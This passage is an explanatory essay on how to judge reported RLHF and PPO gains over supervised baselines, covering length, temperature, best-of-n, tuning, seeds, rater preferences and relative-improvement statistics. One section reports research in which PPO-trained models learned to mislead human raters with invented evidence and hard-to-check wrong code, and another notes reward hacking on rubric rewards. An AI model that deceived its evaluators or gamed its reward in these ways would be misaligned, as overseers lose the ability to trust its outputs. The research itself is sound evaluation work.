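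Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tested the role of length by running PPO with a reward that ignored everything else about the answer:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|.$$

An answer of the target length $L$ gets a reward of 1, and an answer half as long gets 0.5. The researchers kept the KL penalty and trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models for three tasks: general questions that need long answers (WebGPT), technical questions (Stack) and dialogue (RLCD). An LLM judge then compared each model with its supervised baseline on 500 prompts per task. The table gives win rates against the baseline and average answer lengths in tokens. The baseline's answers averaged 100 tokens on WebGPT, 203 on Stack and 59 on RLCD.

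| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a learned reward model | 58% (230 tokens) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Longest of eight baseline answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length reward serves as a control because it contains no information about which answers people prefer, yet it produced nearly the same win rates as the learned reward models. Each figure has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the learned reward models may have had an advantage too small for the experiment to detect. But because the length reward reached 56% to 64%, a PPO win rate in that range is weak evidence that the model learned anything from the human comparisons.

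Length alone can't explain why the model trained for length did well, though. On WebGPT, it had a higher win rate than the longest of eight baseline answers, even though its answers were shorter. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty helped by making the model lengthen its answers with more description, since padding and repetition would take it far from the baseline. Without the penalty, answers on WebGPT and RLCD grew to more than 160 tokens, but the win rates fell to 53% and 51%.

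The researchers also grouped answers by length, in 20-token ranges, and measured how much of the rise in the reward model's score remained among answers of similar length. The share was 53% on Stack, 27% on RLCD and 2% on WebGPT. The WebGPT figure is unreliable because the PPO model's answers were so much longer that few groups contained answers from both models. When a stronger KL penalty kept the PPO model's answers to about 120 tokens, the share was 15%. These shares describe the reward model's score, which can change without any change in human preference.

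Changes to PPO that limited length had different effects on different tasks. One version rescaled the reward during training. On WebGPT, it wrote 128 tokens instead of 230 and won 49% of comparisons with the standard PPO model. The supervised baseline won 42%, so the rescaled version kept most of the gain without most of the extra length. On RLCD, it wrote 82 tokens instead of 94 and won 41%, not far above the baseline's 37%.

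For short summaries, there is better evidence of a gain that length does not explain. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced the summarization study with publicly available Pythia models and used GPT-3.5 as the judge. They compared the 6.9-billion-parameter models' summaries with reference summaries and grouped the results by relative length. The PPO model had a higher win rate than the supervised baseline at every length. Its win rate also rose with length, which could mean that longer summaries were better or that GPT-3.5 is biased toward them.

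### Sampling temperature

PPO also changes how widely a model's answers vary. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the model that would maximise the reward after the KL penalty:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This ideal model gives the same answers as the baseline but in different proportions. With $\beta = 0.05$, as in the summarization study, two answers that are equally likely under the baseline and differ by 0.1 points in reward would end up at odds of 7.4 to 1. A difference of a full point would make the odds about 485 million to 1. PPO doesn't reach this ideal in practice, but it moves the model in the same direction.

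Lowering the temperature also narrows the distribution. At temperature $T$, the model chooses token $i$ with probability proportional to $p_i^{1/T}$, where $p_i$ is its original probability. Suppose that at temperature 1, the supervised baseline answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time and the PPO model 95% of the time. The PPO model's win rate is then 67.5%, counting ties as half a win. At temperature zero, both models always answer correctly, so the win rate is 50%. Users could therefore get the improvement measured at temperature 1 from the baseline by lowering its temperature.

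This explanation does not fit the summarization study well. Stiennon and colleagues tried a range of temperatures and nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens. Very low temperatures gave the best summaries, and the final evaluation used a temperature of zero for every model.

Rafailov and colleagues found that a high temperature can instead lower the PPO model's win rate. They compared training methods on the same Reddit summarization task, using the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J and temperatures from 0 to 1. Their PPO model did best at zero, where GPT-4 preferred its summaries to the references 57% of the time. At high temperatures, its win rate could fall to that of GPT-J without fine-tuning.

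People also compared several kinds of summary with those that the PPO model wrote at temperature 0. The supervised baseline at temperature 0.25 won 43% of these comparisons, while the PPO model at temperature 1 won only 17%. Raising the PPO model's temperature from 0 to 1 therefore made a much bigger difference than replacing it with the baseline. By the Bradley–Terry conversion, the PPO model at temperature 1 would beat the baseline at 0.25 only about 21% of the time.

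The human result for the baseline comes from 122 respondents. If each made one comparison, the margin of error is about ±9 points, so even PPO's lead at its best temperature is uncertain.

Evaluators can avoid accidentally handicapping a model by choosing the best temperature for each one on a separate set of prompts. If the product will run at a fixed temperature, comparing the models at that temperature is also useful, but it only shows which does better at that setting.

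### The best of several baseline answers

Best-of-$n$ sampling, which Bansal and colleagues used with $n = 64$, draws $n$ answers from the supervised baseline and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, without any reinforcement learning. If PPO does no better than this, the gain comes from using the reward model to select good answers that the baseline could already write.

When a reward model selects the best of $n$ baseline answers, it will prefer that answer to another random baseline answer with probability $n/(n+1)$, because each of the $n+1$ answers is equally likely to have the highest score. This is 80% for $n = 4$ and 94% for $n = 16$. If people agree with the reward model on 70% of such pairs, they will prefer the selected answer 62% and 68% of the time. A baseline that gets a few attempts per prompt may therefore match a PPO win rate in the 60s. The advantage is smaller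 against the baseline at temperature zero, since its most probable answer is often better than a random one.

Best-of-$n$ also stays close to the baseline. An answer that scores higher than a share $u$ of the baseline's answers becomes $n u^{n-1}$ times as likely to appear. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected answers gives a KL divergence of

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

provided that no two answers have the same score. For $n = 64$, this is 3.2 nats, compared with 14 for the larger PPO model in the summarization study. This small shift was enough for the 11.2-point gain that Bansal and colleagues measured.

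Rafailov and colleagues used best-of-$n$ as a strong baseline on both summarization and dialogue. On dialogue, they found no benefit beyond 128 answers. They also could not find a prompt or temperature at which a publicly available PPO model beat an ordinary pretrained model on dialogue, so they used best-of-128 as a rough substitute for PPO. This was reasonable because both methods optimize the same reward, but it assumes that they perform about equally well, which the study did not test directly.

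Even if PPO only ties with best-of-128 on quality, it may still be more practical, because it needs to write only one answer per request, while best-of-128 requires 128 answers and as many reward model scores. However, developers can also train the baseline to imitate the selected answers, a method called best-of-$n$ cloning, and the resulting model also needs to write only one answer. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) included this method in a comparison of more than 3,500 training runs with 2-billion-parameter Gemma models. According to a 7-billion-parameter judge, the cloned model beat the supervised baseline on 68% of summaries and 58% of dialogue prompts, while PPO beat it on 58% and 59%. With 200 prompts, each figure has a margin of error of about 7 points, so PPO shows no advantage over imitating the baseline's own best answers.

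### More data and more tuning

PPO also benefits from data that the supervised baseline lacks. In the summarization study, these were nearly 65,000 comparisons, which took raters thousands of hours. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that they did not train a baseline on an equivalent amount of high-quality human demonstrations, because collecting them would have cost too much. If the same raters had spent those hours writing summaries, the supervised model might also have improved. The study therefore shows that comparisons and PPO together beat imitating Reddit posters, but not that raters' time is better spent on comparisons than on writing examples.

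A control that takes less compute is to fine-tune the baseline on the answers that raters preferred. Rafailov and colleagues tried this on Reddit summaries and found no significant improvement over the supervised baseline, which makes it less likely that PPO's gains come simply from training on more good text. But the control is weak when the preferred answers are only the better of two mediocre ones, and it ignores the information in the rejected answers. Best-of-$n$ cloning may have done better in the later comparison because it can select from more answers, although the two studies used different models.

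Developers may also put more effort into tuning the new method than the baseline. The summarization study shows little sign of this, since Stiennon and colleagues tried at least seven learning rates for each supervised baseline but chose PPO's from a small number of experiments. However, the baselines stored their weights in a less precise number format, an oversight the researchers noticed too late to correct. They estimate that the more precise format would have helped the baselines no more than a 20% increase in model size would, while their smaller PPO model beat a supervised model ten times its size. Huang and colleagues avoided separate tuning by using one learning rate for every stage, and their PPO models still gained.

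Spangher and colleagues gave every algorithm the same tuning budget: three values for each of three settings, or 27 combinations. The supervised baseline was fixed, so the tuning was fair between algorithms but gave all of them an advantage over the baseline. Extra tuning and a reward model still did not guarantee a gain. On summaries, as judged by the larger model, GRPO won 75% of comparisons with the baseline, but four other methods lost more often than they won, including deep Q-learning, which won only 35%.

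The researchers estimated the judge's accuracy at 70%. If its errors favoured neither model, PPO's 58% win rate on summaries would correspond to a true win rate of about 70%, but the margin of error would grow to ±17 points.

### Choosing a checkpoint

Trying many versions of a model creates a false gain if developers choose the winner on the same prompts they use for the final result. Suppose 27 PPO models are all exactly as good as the baseline, and a developer tests each on 200 prompts. The highest of the 27 win rates will be about 57% on average, but the winner would average 50% on fresh prompts. Choosing among checkpoints, the versions of a model that developers save during training, creates the same problem. Stiennon and colleagues avoided it by choosing models on 1,913 posts that they left out of the final evaluation.

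Choosing the supervised checkpoint is harder, because it is the starting point for reinforcement learning and often also the baseline in the evaluation. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) challenges the common assumption that a model that scores better after supervised fine-tuning will also be better after reinforcement learning. The paper studies reasoning tasks whose answers a program can check. It examines models trained on different amounts of the same data, with different learning rates and numbers of passes, and models trained in the same way on different datasets.

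If the best supervised checkpoint is not the best starting point for reinforcement learning, the choice of baseline can change the measured gain considerably. Suppose supervised checkpoint A scores 60 and reaches 66 after reinforcement learning, while checkpoint B scores 55 and reaches 70. A developer who wants the best final model should start from B. The gain over B is 15 points, which is the effect of reinforcement learning on that checkpoint. The gain over A, the best supervised model, is 10 points, which is what users gain from the extra stage.

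### Differences between training runs

Two PPO runs with identical settings can differ because of the random seed, which determines the order of the data and the random choices in sampling. Huang and colleagues trained each of their three model sizes with four seeds. Two of the four 1-billion-parameter PPO runs over-optimized the reward model, with KL divergences of around 50 and 85 nats. GPT-3.5 chose their summaries over the references less than 20% of the time. One of these models produced long strings of words without spaces.

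A developer who trained only one model of this size could easily have concluded that PPO ruins summaries, or that it works well. Training several and choosing the one with the highest reward would have selected a failed run, because the two failed runs had higher rewards than the others, even after the KL penalty.

The 1-billion-parameter reward models were probably part of the problem. They agreed with GPT-3.5 on about 40% of answer pairs, which is worse than chance, while the 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter reward models agreed with it on 73% and 77%. The larger PPO models did much better, and GPT-3.5 preferred the best of them to the reference summaries nearly 80% of the time. The average over all seeds, including the failures, is a better guide to what PPO usually achieves. With four seeds, the 95% margin for this average is about 1.6 times the standard deviation between runs, so a standard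 deviation of 5 points gives a margin of ±8 points.

### Shared preferences

The people who supply the comparisons for a reward model often grade the final answers too, so a model trained with PPO may score higher because it has learned their personal preferences.

Ouyang and colleagues tested for this with held-out raters, who had produced none of the training data. These raters ranked the models much as the original raters did and also strongly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3. In a second test, the researchers divided the original raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models predicted the remaining group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for raters whose choices were in the training data. The small drop of 2.8 points suggests that the reward models learned mostly preferences the raters shared.

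Neither test can detect a bias that all the raters share, and the held-out raters came from the same suppliers as the original group. Raters from other backgrounds, or the customers who wrote the prompts, might rank the models differently.

An LLM judge that played no part in training can still share preferences with the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues had both people and GPT-4 compare summaries from the supervised baseline and the PPO model. People chose the baseline's summary 43% of the time. GPT-4 chose it 27% of the time when asked which summary covered the important points better, and 32% when also asked to consider conciseness. With the first prompt, GPT-4 liked longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. The human sample was small, but a developer who relied on GPT-4 would have reported a PPO win rate of around 70% instead of 57%.

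Raters can also judge quality differently from the researchers who hired them. In a 2019 study by Ziegler and colleagues, raters preferred summaries that copied sentences from the original text, and PPO produced models that mostly copied. The raters considered these summaries good, but the researchers thought they were fairly poor. A win rate from those raters would have been a poor measure of what the researchers wanted, even though it would have accurately reflected the raters' preferences.

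Stiennon and colleagues responded by training their raters more closely, answering their questions in a shared chat room and giving them regular feedback. On a set of summaries from the smaller supervised baseline, raters then agreed with researchers 77 ± 2% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73 ± 4% of the time. This is good evidence that the raters had learned the researchers' standard, but it doesn't rule out errors that both groups overlook.

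### Approval without correctness

When questions have known answers, researchers can check whether approval and correctness rise together. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did this for reading comprehension and programming in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on examples for each task, then trained it further with PPO.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The researchers tried two reward models, a task-specific one trained on people's judgements of such arguments and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. In the programming task, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for the problem and 0 otherwise. The researchers chose this rule because people in a pilot study had checked programs with an average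 of only 2.4 simple tests.

The main evaluation used 250 questions per task. For reading, 35 raters had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. For programming, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Raters earned more for correct judgements, never saw the same question twice and did not know which model had produced an output. In the table, the false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that raters accepted as correct, counting only questions that both models got wrong.

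| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate, before and after PPO | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate, before and after PPO | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. After PPO with the task-specific reward, raters were wrong more than half the time.

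The figures also show where the extra approval came from. Let $F_+$ be the share of all outputs that are wrong but approved, and $F_-$ the share that are correct but rejected. Then

$$\text{approval} - \text{correctness} = F_+ - F_-, \qquad \text{error rate} = F_+ + F_-.$$

For programming, approval and the error rate both rose by about 14 points. If correctness stayed the same, $F_+$ must have risen by about 14 points and $F_-$ hardly at all, so nearly all the extra approvals were of wrong programs. For reading, $F_+$ rose by about 8 points with the general reward. With the task-specific reward, $F_+$ rose by about 11 points and $F_-$ by about 5, so raters also rejected more correct answers.

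Less careful rating doesn't easily explain these results. Raters used the full three minutes on reading questions for both models. On programs, they spent slightly longer on the PPO model's output (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the setup, so the effect did not come from a few gullible raters. The evidence is weakest for programming, where there were only ten raters and the p value was 0.049.

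The outputs suggest how the raters went wrong. Both reading models invented evidence, but the PPO model's was more convincing. In one case it supported a wrong answer with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and a rater cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. The baseline's arguments were easier to reject because they sometimes supported one answer and then the other. In programming, the PPO model's wrong programs were harder to read and could pass every test a rater wrote. One such program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the baseline's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but typically failed a rater's first test.

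The conditions made mistakes likely. A passage of 5,000 tokens takes most people about a quarter of an hour to read, so raters with three minutes had to rely on the model's argument. A Reddit post of a few hundred words is much easier to check against its summary. The programming reward was also narrower than a typical reward model, because a program needed to pass only two easy tests. Still, this reward matched human verdicts almost as well as people matched one another, with a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.63 between people. Wen and colleagues asked only for verdicts on single outputs, so their results don't show how often raters would be misled when comparing two answers.

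When the researchers used true correctness as the reward in a further experiment, correctness improved and the wrong outputs misled raters far less often. PPO could therefore improve the models, but only with a reward that measured the right thing. Most open-ended requests have no answer key to build such a reward from. Evaluators can still include some prompts with known answers, or give a few experts unlimited time to check a sample, and see whether the PPO model's lead remains.

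## What a relative improvement says, and what it leaves open

A relative improvement is the gain divided by the baseline's result. For the summarization study's win rates of 61% and 43%, it is 42%. These win rates also yield several other figures, as do the shares of top grades, 45% and 20%. In the table, a success is a win or a grade of 7.

| Measure | Wins, 43% to 61% | Top grades, 20% to 45% | Question it answers |
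|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 18 points | 25 points | How many more successes are there in 100 prompts? |
| Relative gain in successes | 42% more | 125% more | How many extra successes are there for every 100 the baseline had? |
| Relative drop in failures | 32% fewer | 31% fewer | How many fewer failures are there for every 100 the baseline had? |
| Odds ratio | 2.07 | 3.27 | By what factor do the odds of success rise? |

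The gain in top grades looks three times as large as the gain in wins when counted in successes, but the two gains are almost the same size when counted in failures. All these figures are correct, so a developer who wants an impressive number can choose among them after seeing the results.

The best measure depends on the use. With an 18-point gain in win rate, someone who reads 100 summaries gets 18 more that beat the reference, whatever the baseline was. If failures are serious, the relative drop in failures is more useful. A model that goes from 98% to 99% safe answers gives about 1% more safe answers but half as many unsafe ones.

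The baseline also limits how large a relative improvement can be. A model that wins 80% of the time can improve by at most 25%, while one that wins 4% of the time can improve by up to 2,400%. In the AlpacaEval results described earlier, adding RLSR raised the Llama model's win rate by 165% from a baseline of 4%, and the larger Qwen model's by 22% from a baseline of 37%. Qwen still gained more percentage points.

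None of the figures means that the answers became 42% better or that the PPO model improved on 42% of the prompts. "32% fewer losses" is a net figure, so the PPO model may have turned more than 32% of the baseline's losses into wins while losing some comparisons that the baseline had won.

### Where the scale starts

The percentage improvement in a mean grade also depends on how the scale is numbered. Suppose the mean rises from 4.0 to 4.6 on a scale from 1 to 7, a relative improvement of 15%. If the seven grades had been numbered from 0 to 6, the same judgements of the same answers would give means of 3.0 and 3.6, an improvement of 20%. With grades from −3 to 3, the means would be 0 and 0.6, and the percentage would be undefined.

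If $m_B$ and $m_P$ are the means for the baseline and the PPO model, adding a constant $c$ to every grade changes the relative improvement to

$$\frac{(m_P + c) - (m_B + c)}{m_B + c} = \frac{m_P - m_B}{m_B + c}.$$

Adding a constant to every grade changes the percentage improvement, because it changes the baseline but not the gain. Stretching the 0-to-6 scale to run from 0 to 100 still gives 20%, because multiplying every grade by a constant doesn't affect the percentage.

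The classic argument against such percentages comes from the psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*. He classified scales by the changes that leave their information intact. An interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, allows both a new unit and a new zero. A rise from 10 to 20 °C is a 100% increase in Celsius but a 36% increase in Fahrenheit (50 to 68). Stevens concluded that it is meaningless to call one value on such a scale some proportion greater than another. Ratios require a scale with a true zero, such as length. A plank that is 20% longer than another in inches is also 20% longer in centimetres. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) summarises his rule as using only statistics that stay the same under every legitimate way of assigning the numbers.

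A percentage of a mean grade is meaningful only if the grades have equal steps and a true zero. Grades from 1 to 7 may not have equal steps. A natural zero might be an answer that is no better or worse than no answer. This point could lie somewhere in the middle of the scale, because some answers, such as dangerous medical advice, are worse than no answer.

Researchers who evaluate search engines have had the same dispute. *Some Common Mistakes In IR Evaluation, And How They Can Be Avoided* (2018) lists relative improvements of arithmetic means among the field's errors.

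Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, argue that the type of scale should not decide which statistics people may use. They retell a story by the statistician Frederic Lord about a professor accused of selling football shirts with unusually low numbers to first-year students. The professor protests that the numbers are only labels, but a statistician averages them anyway and uses the result to answer whether they were too low. What a statistic means depends on the question. Stevens himself accepted that averaging ordinal data often leads to useful results.

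By the same reasoning, "15%" can serve as shorthand if everyone in a project uses the same 1-to-7 scale and the report gives both means, because readers can then recover the gain of 0.6 points. But the percentage adds little in that case, and it can mislead readers who compare it with another percentage. Suppose one method raises a mean grade from 2.5 to 3.0 and another raises a different baseline from 5.0 to 6.1. The gains are 20% and 22%, so the second method seems slightly better. If the same scale were numbered from 0 to 6, the gains would be 33% and 28%, and the first method would seem better.

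The 42% improvement in win rate is well defined in a way that the 15% isn't, because zero wins means the same thing to everyone. Velleman and Wilkinson use percentages as an example of data that Stevens's categories don't fit well, since percentages are bounded at both ends and can't be shifted. But the change can be counted from either end, so the same result gives 42% more wins and 32% fewer losses.

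A ratio of two differences does not depend on where the rating scale's zero is. If the baseline averages 4.0, the PPO model 4.6 and human experts 5.2, the PPO model has closed half the gap between the baseline and the experts. This is true however the evaluators number the grades, as long as the steps between grades are equal.

### An interval for a ratio

A relative improvement is uncertain because both of its parts are. The usual method works with the logarithm of the ratio, which turns division into subtraction. A small error in an estimated win rate $\hat p$ changes its logarithm by about that error divided by $p$, so

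$$\text{Var}(\ln \hat p) \approx \frac{1}{p^2}\cdot\frac{p(1-p)}{n} = \frac{1-p}{np}.$$

If the two win rates come from separate sets of $n$ prompts, their variances add up:

$$\text{SE}\left(\ln\frac{\hat p_P}{\hat p_B}\right) \approx \sqrt{\frac{1-p_P}{n\,p_P} + \frac{1-p_B}{n\,p_B}}.$$

With 100 prompts per model and win rates of 61% and 43%, the ratio of the win rates is 1.42 and its logarithm is 0.35. The standard error of the logarithm is $\sqrt{0.39/61 + 0.57/43} = 0.14$. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives 0.075 and 0.624, which correspond to ratios of 1.08 and 1.87. The 95% interval for "42% more wins" therefore runs from about 8% to 87%. It extends further above 42% than below because it is symmetric on the logarithmic scale.

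| Measure, 100 prompts per model | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 18 points | 4 to 32 points |
| More wins | 42% | 8% to 87% |
| Fewer losses | 32% | 8% to 49% |
| Odds ratio | 2.07 | 1.18 to 3.64 |

All four intervals show the PPO model ahead, but the size of its lead is very uncertain. Reporting "42%" alone makes the estimate look far more precise than it is.

Testing both models on the same prompts usually narrows the interval for the relative gain. If the correlation between their wins is 0.5, the interval narrows to 16% to 73%. A weak baseline widens the interval. If the baseline wins 4 of 100 comparisons and the PPO model wins 10 of another 100, the relative gain is 150%, with an interval from a 19% loss to a 670% gain. Two more wins for the baseline would cut the estimate to 67%.

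The same method works for mean grades if all the grades are positive. If the mean rises from 4.0 to 4.6 on 100 shared prompts, with standard deviations of 1.5 and a correlation of 0.5, the interval for the relative improvement is 7% to 23%. The difference is 0.6 ± 0.3 points. Numbering the grades from 0 would change the interval for the percentage but not the interval for the difference.

### Other ways to report the gain

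The simplest alternative is to report the raw difference with its interval. This difference doesn't depend on where the scale's zero is set, but readers need to know the scale to judge whether 0.6 points is a lot.

The standardized difference divides the gain by the standard deviation of the grades:

$$d = \frac{m_P - m_B}{s}.$$

With $s = 1.5$, a gain of 0.6 points gives $d = 0.4$. Since $d$ doesn't depend on the scale's zero or unit, one can roughly compare studies that use different scales. But it does depend on how varied the answers are. If the evaluation set contained only prompts of similar difficulty and $s$ fell to 1, the same gain would give $d = 0.6$. Reports also need to name the standard deviation they used. Dividing by the standard deviation of the paired differences gives 0.4 if the two models' grades have a correlation of 0.5, and 0.63 if the correlation is 0.8.

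One can also estimate the probability that a random answer from the PPO model gets a higher grade than a random answer from the baseline, counting ties as half:

$$A = P(Y_P > Y_B) + \tfrac12 P(Y_P = Y_B).$$

$A$ uses only the order of the grades, so it doesn't depend on how they are numbered or whether the steps between them are equal. It differs from a win rate because the two answers it compares can belong to different prompts. If quality is normally distributed and $d = 0.4$, $A$ is 61%. On the same prompt, the PPO model's answer would be better 66% of the time if the correlation between the two models' answer quality were 0.5, and 74% if it were 0.8, because comparing answers to one prompt removes the effect of its difficulty.

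A single number still may not show what changed. The table gives the grades of 100 answers from a baseline and from two imaginary PPO models.

| Grade | Baseline | PPO model A | PPO model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 15 |
| 2 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| 3 | 20 | 13 | 10 |
| 4 | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| 5 | 20 | 27 | 15 |
| 6 | 10 | 17 | 15 |
| 7 | 5 | 10 | 30 |
| Mean | 4.0 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Probability of outranking the baseline | – | 62% | 60% |

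Both PPO models improve the mean by 15%, and their probabilities of outranking the baseline are nearly equal. But model A writes fewer terrible answers than the baseline, while model B writes three times as many. Most people would choose A for medical advice, but B may be better for a tool that suggests slogans, where users throw away the bad ones. Reporting the full distribution takes only seven numbers per model, and readers can calculate all the other measures from it except those that depend on matching answers to the same prompt.

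### A published example

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported "up to a 28% relative improvement" on HealthBench-1k, a set of 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers. Each prompt has a list of criteria that add or subtract points. An answer's score is its net points divided by the maximum possible.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. In the best version, an LLM judge read each answer together with a checklist written for that prompt and gave a grade from 1 to 10 as the reward. The baseline for the 28%, called Simple-Likert, was trained in the same way but without the checklist. The figure therefore compares two kinds of reward within reinforcement learning and doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds to a supervised model. *Rubrics as Rewards*, the announcement by Scale AI, where the researchers worked, also gives the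 scores themselves, 0.2489 for Simple-Likert and 0.3194 with the checklist, so readers can see that the gain is 7 points out of 100.

The paper's results include three other possible baselines.

| Baseline | Its score | Gain of the best version | Relative improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B without further training | 0.0818 | 0.238 | 290% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the developer's own tuned version | 0.2359 | 0.084 | 35% |
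| Simple-Likert | 0.2489 | 0.071 | 28% |
| Reference-Likert, where the judge sees a reference answer | 0.3155 | 0.004 | 1% |

Simple-Likert is a sensible baseline for testing whether checklists help. Reference-Likert, whose judge sees the reference answer directly, matters too, because Gunjal and colleagues used reference answers to write the checklists. The checklists bring almost no gain over Reference-Likert on this test. Only a separate experiment includes a supervised model. In that experiment, training on expert answers gave a score of 0.204 and training with the Simple-Likert reward gave 0.239, a relative improvement of 17%.

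The words "up to" also mean that the figure is the best result. The study tested five versions of the method, and their results against Simple-Likert ranged from 1% worse to 28% better. In another comparison, the advantage of checklists varied with the judge that supplied the reward. It was 21% with the smallest judge, Qwen-7B-Instruct, 0.4% with Qwen-14B-Instruct and 10% with GPT-4o-mini.

The main results include no confidence interval for the HealthBench scores. If scores for single answers had a standard deviation of 0.3, a plausible value for this scale, the 28% improvement would have a 95% interval of about 17% to 41%, assuming the two models' scores are independent. The choice of prompts would then be unlikely to explain the lead over Simple-Likert, but could easily explain the much smaller lead over Reference-Likert. This calculation ignores variation between training runs. Gunjal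 and colleagues also report using GPT-4o-mini as the judge in all experiments. It supplied the reward during training, and if it also graded the test answers, part of the gain could reflect its preferences.

On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, *Rubrics as Rewards* first reported a 13% relative improvement, from 34.1% to 38.6% correct, with standard deviations over four runs of the test. These imply a 95% interval for the difference of about −2 to 11 percentage points, so the gain could be zero even without counting the uncertainty from the choice of questions. The later conference version reports relative improvements of 31% on HealthBench, slightly more than before, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a drop of almost half.

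HealthBench also provides a real example of how moving a scale's zero changes the relative improvement. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a checklist reward and scored the same answers in two ways. Under the original method, the score rose from 0.212 to 0.308, an improvement of 45%. Under the second, which gives credit for each penalty avoided, it rose from 0.474 to 0.539, or 14%.

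For a prompt with $P$ points for good content and $N$ penalty points, the new score is

$$x' = \frac{Px + N}{P + N},$$

where $x$ is the original score. This is a change of unit and zero, exactly the kind that Stevens allowed for interval scales. In the original version, zero means that an answer earns no more points than it loses. In the new one, it means that the answer has none of the desired content and makes every listed mistake. Neither is obviously the true zero of medical quality.

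Mahmoud and colleagues then had three LLM judges grade the answers from 1 to 7 without a checklist. The mean for overall quality fell from 4.64 to 4.41, or 5%. Completeness rose from 4.60 to 5.44, but factual correctness fell from 4.78 to 4.36 and conciseness from 5.42 to 4.04, while the answers became 67% longer. Depending on the measure, the same training made the answers 45% better, 14% better or 5% worse. The first two figures differ only in how they are calculated. The third reflects a different idea of quality, and it comes from language models, so it doesn't establish what patients or doctors would prefer. But it shows that a gain on a checklist need not be a gain in overall quality, and the same limit applies to the 28%.

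### Testing a sentence

The claim "PPO improved mean rated quality by 15% over SFT" gives neither the baseline's mean nor the gain in points. If the scale runs from 1 to 7, the baseline's mean could be anything from 1.0 to 6.1, and the gain anything from 0.15 to 0.9 points. Without more information, a reader can conclude only that one PPO model had a higher mean rating than one supervised model in one evaluation.

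| Conclusion | What a reader needs to know |
|---|---|
| The gain is large enough to matter | Both means, the lowest and highest grades, and the descriptions of the grades |
| The gain is not due to chance | The numbers of prompts, raters and grades per prompt, and an interval that allows for related grades |
| The comparison was fair | Whether the same raters graded both models on the same prompts, and how the evaluators treated missing answers |
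| Most answers improved | The win rate on shared prompts, with its rule for ties |
| Few answers became terrible | How often each model got each grade |
| Users would prefer the PPO model | Where the prompts came from, who the raters were, what they looked for and how much time they had |
| The PPO stage caused the gain | Both models' training data, tuning, answer lengths and decoding settings, and how developers chose the checkpoints |
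| PPO would work again | Results from several training runs, including the failures |
| PPO beats a method with a reported gain of 10% | Results for both methods with the same baseline, scale, prompts and raters |

Much of this could come from a standard form. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (Shimorina and Belz, 2021) is a template for recording a single human evaluation. Researchers enter the number of outputs per system, how they selected those outputs, and the sample's statistical power. They also record how many evaluators took part, how the evaluators were recruited and trained, whether they were experts, and whether they included any of the researchers. The template distinguishes random from manual selection, which matters here because a developer could pick prompts that suit the new model. Its five questions about the systems cover their inputs, outputs, task and languages, so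 a study of PPO would have to describe the training and decoding separately.

A more useful version of the sentence might read: "We drew 100 prompts at random from last month's requests, and the same rater graded both answers to each prompt on a scale from 1 to 7. The mean grade was 4.0 for the supervised baseline and 4.6 for the PPO model, a difference of 0.6 points (95% interval 0.3 to 0.9)." Readers can calculate the percentage from the two means.
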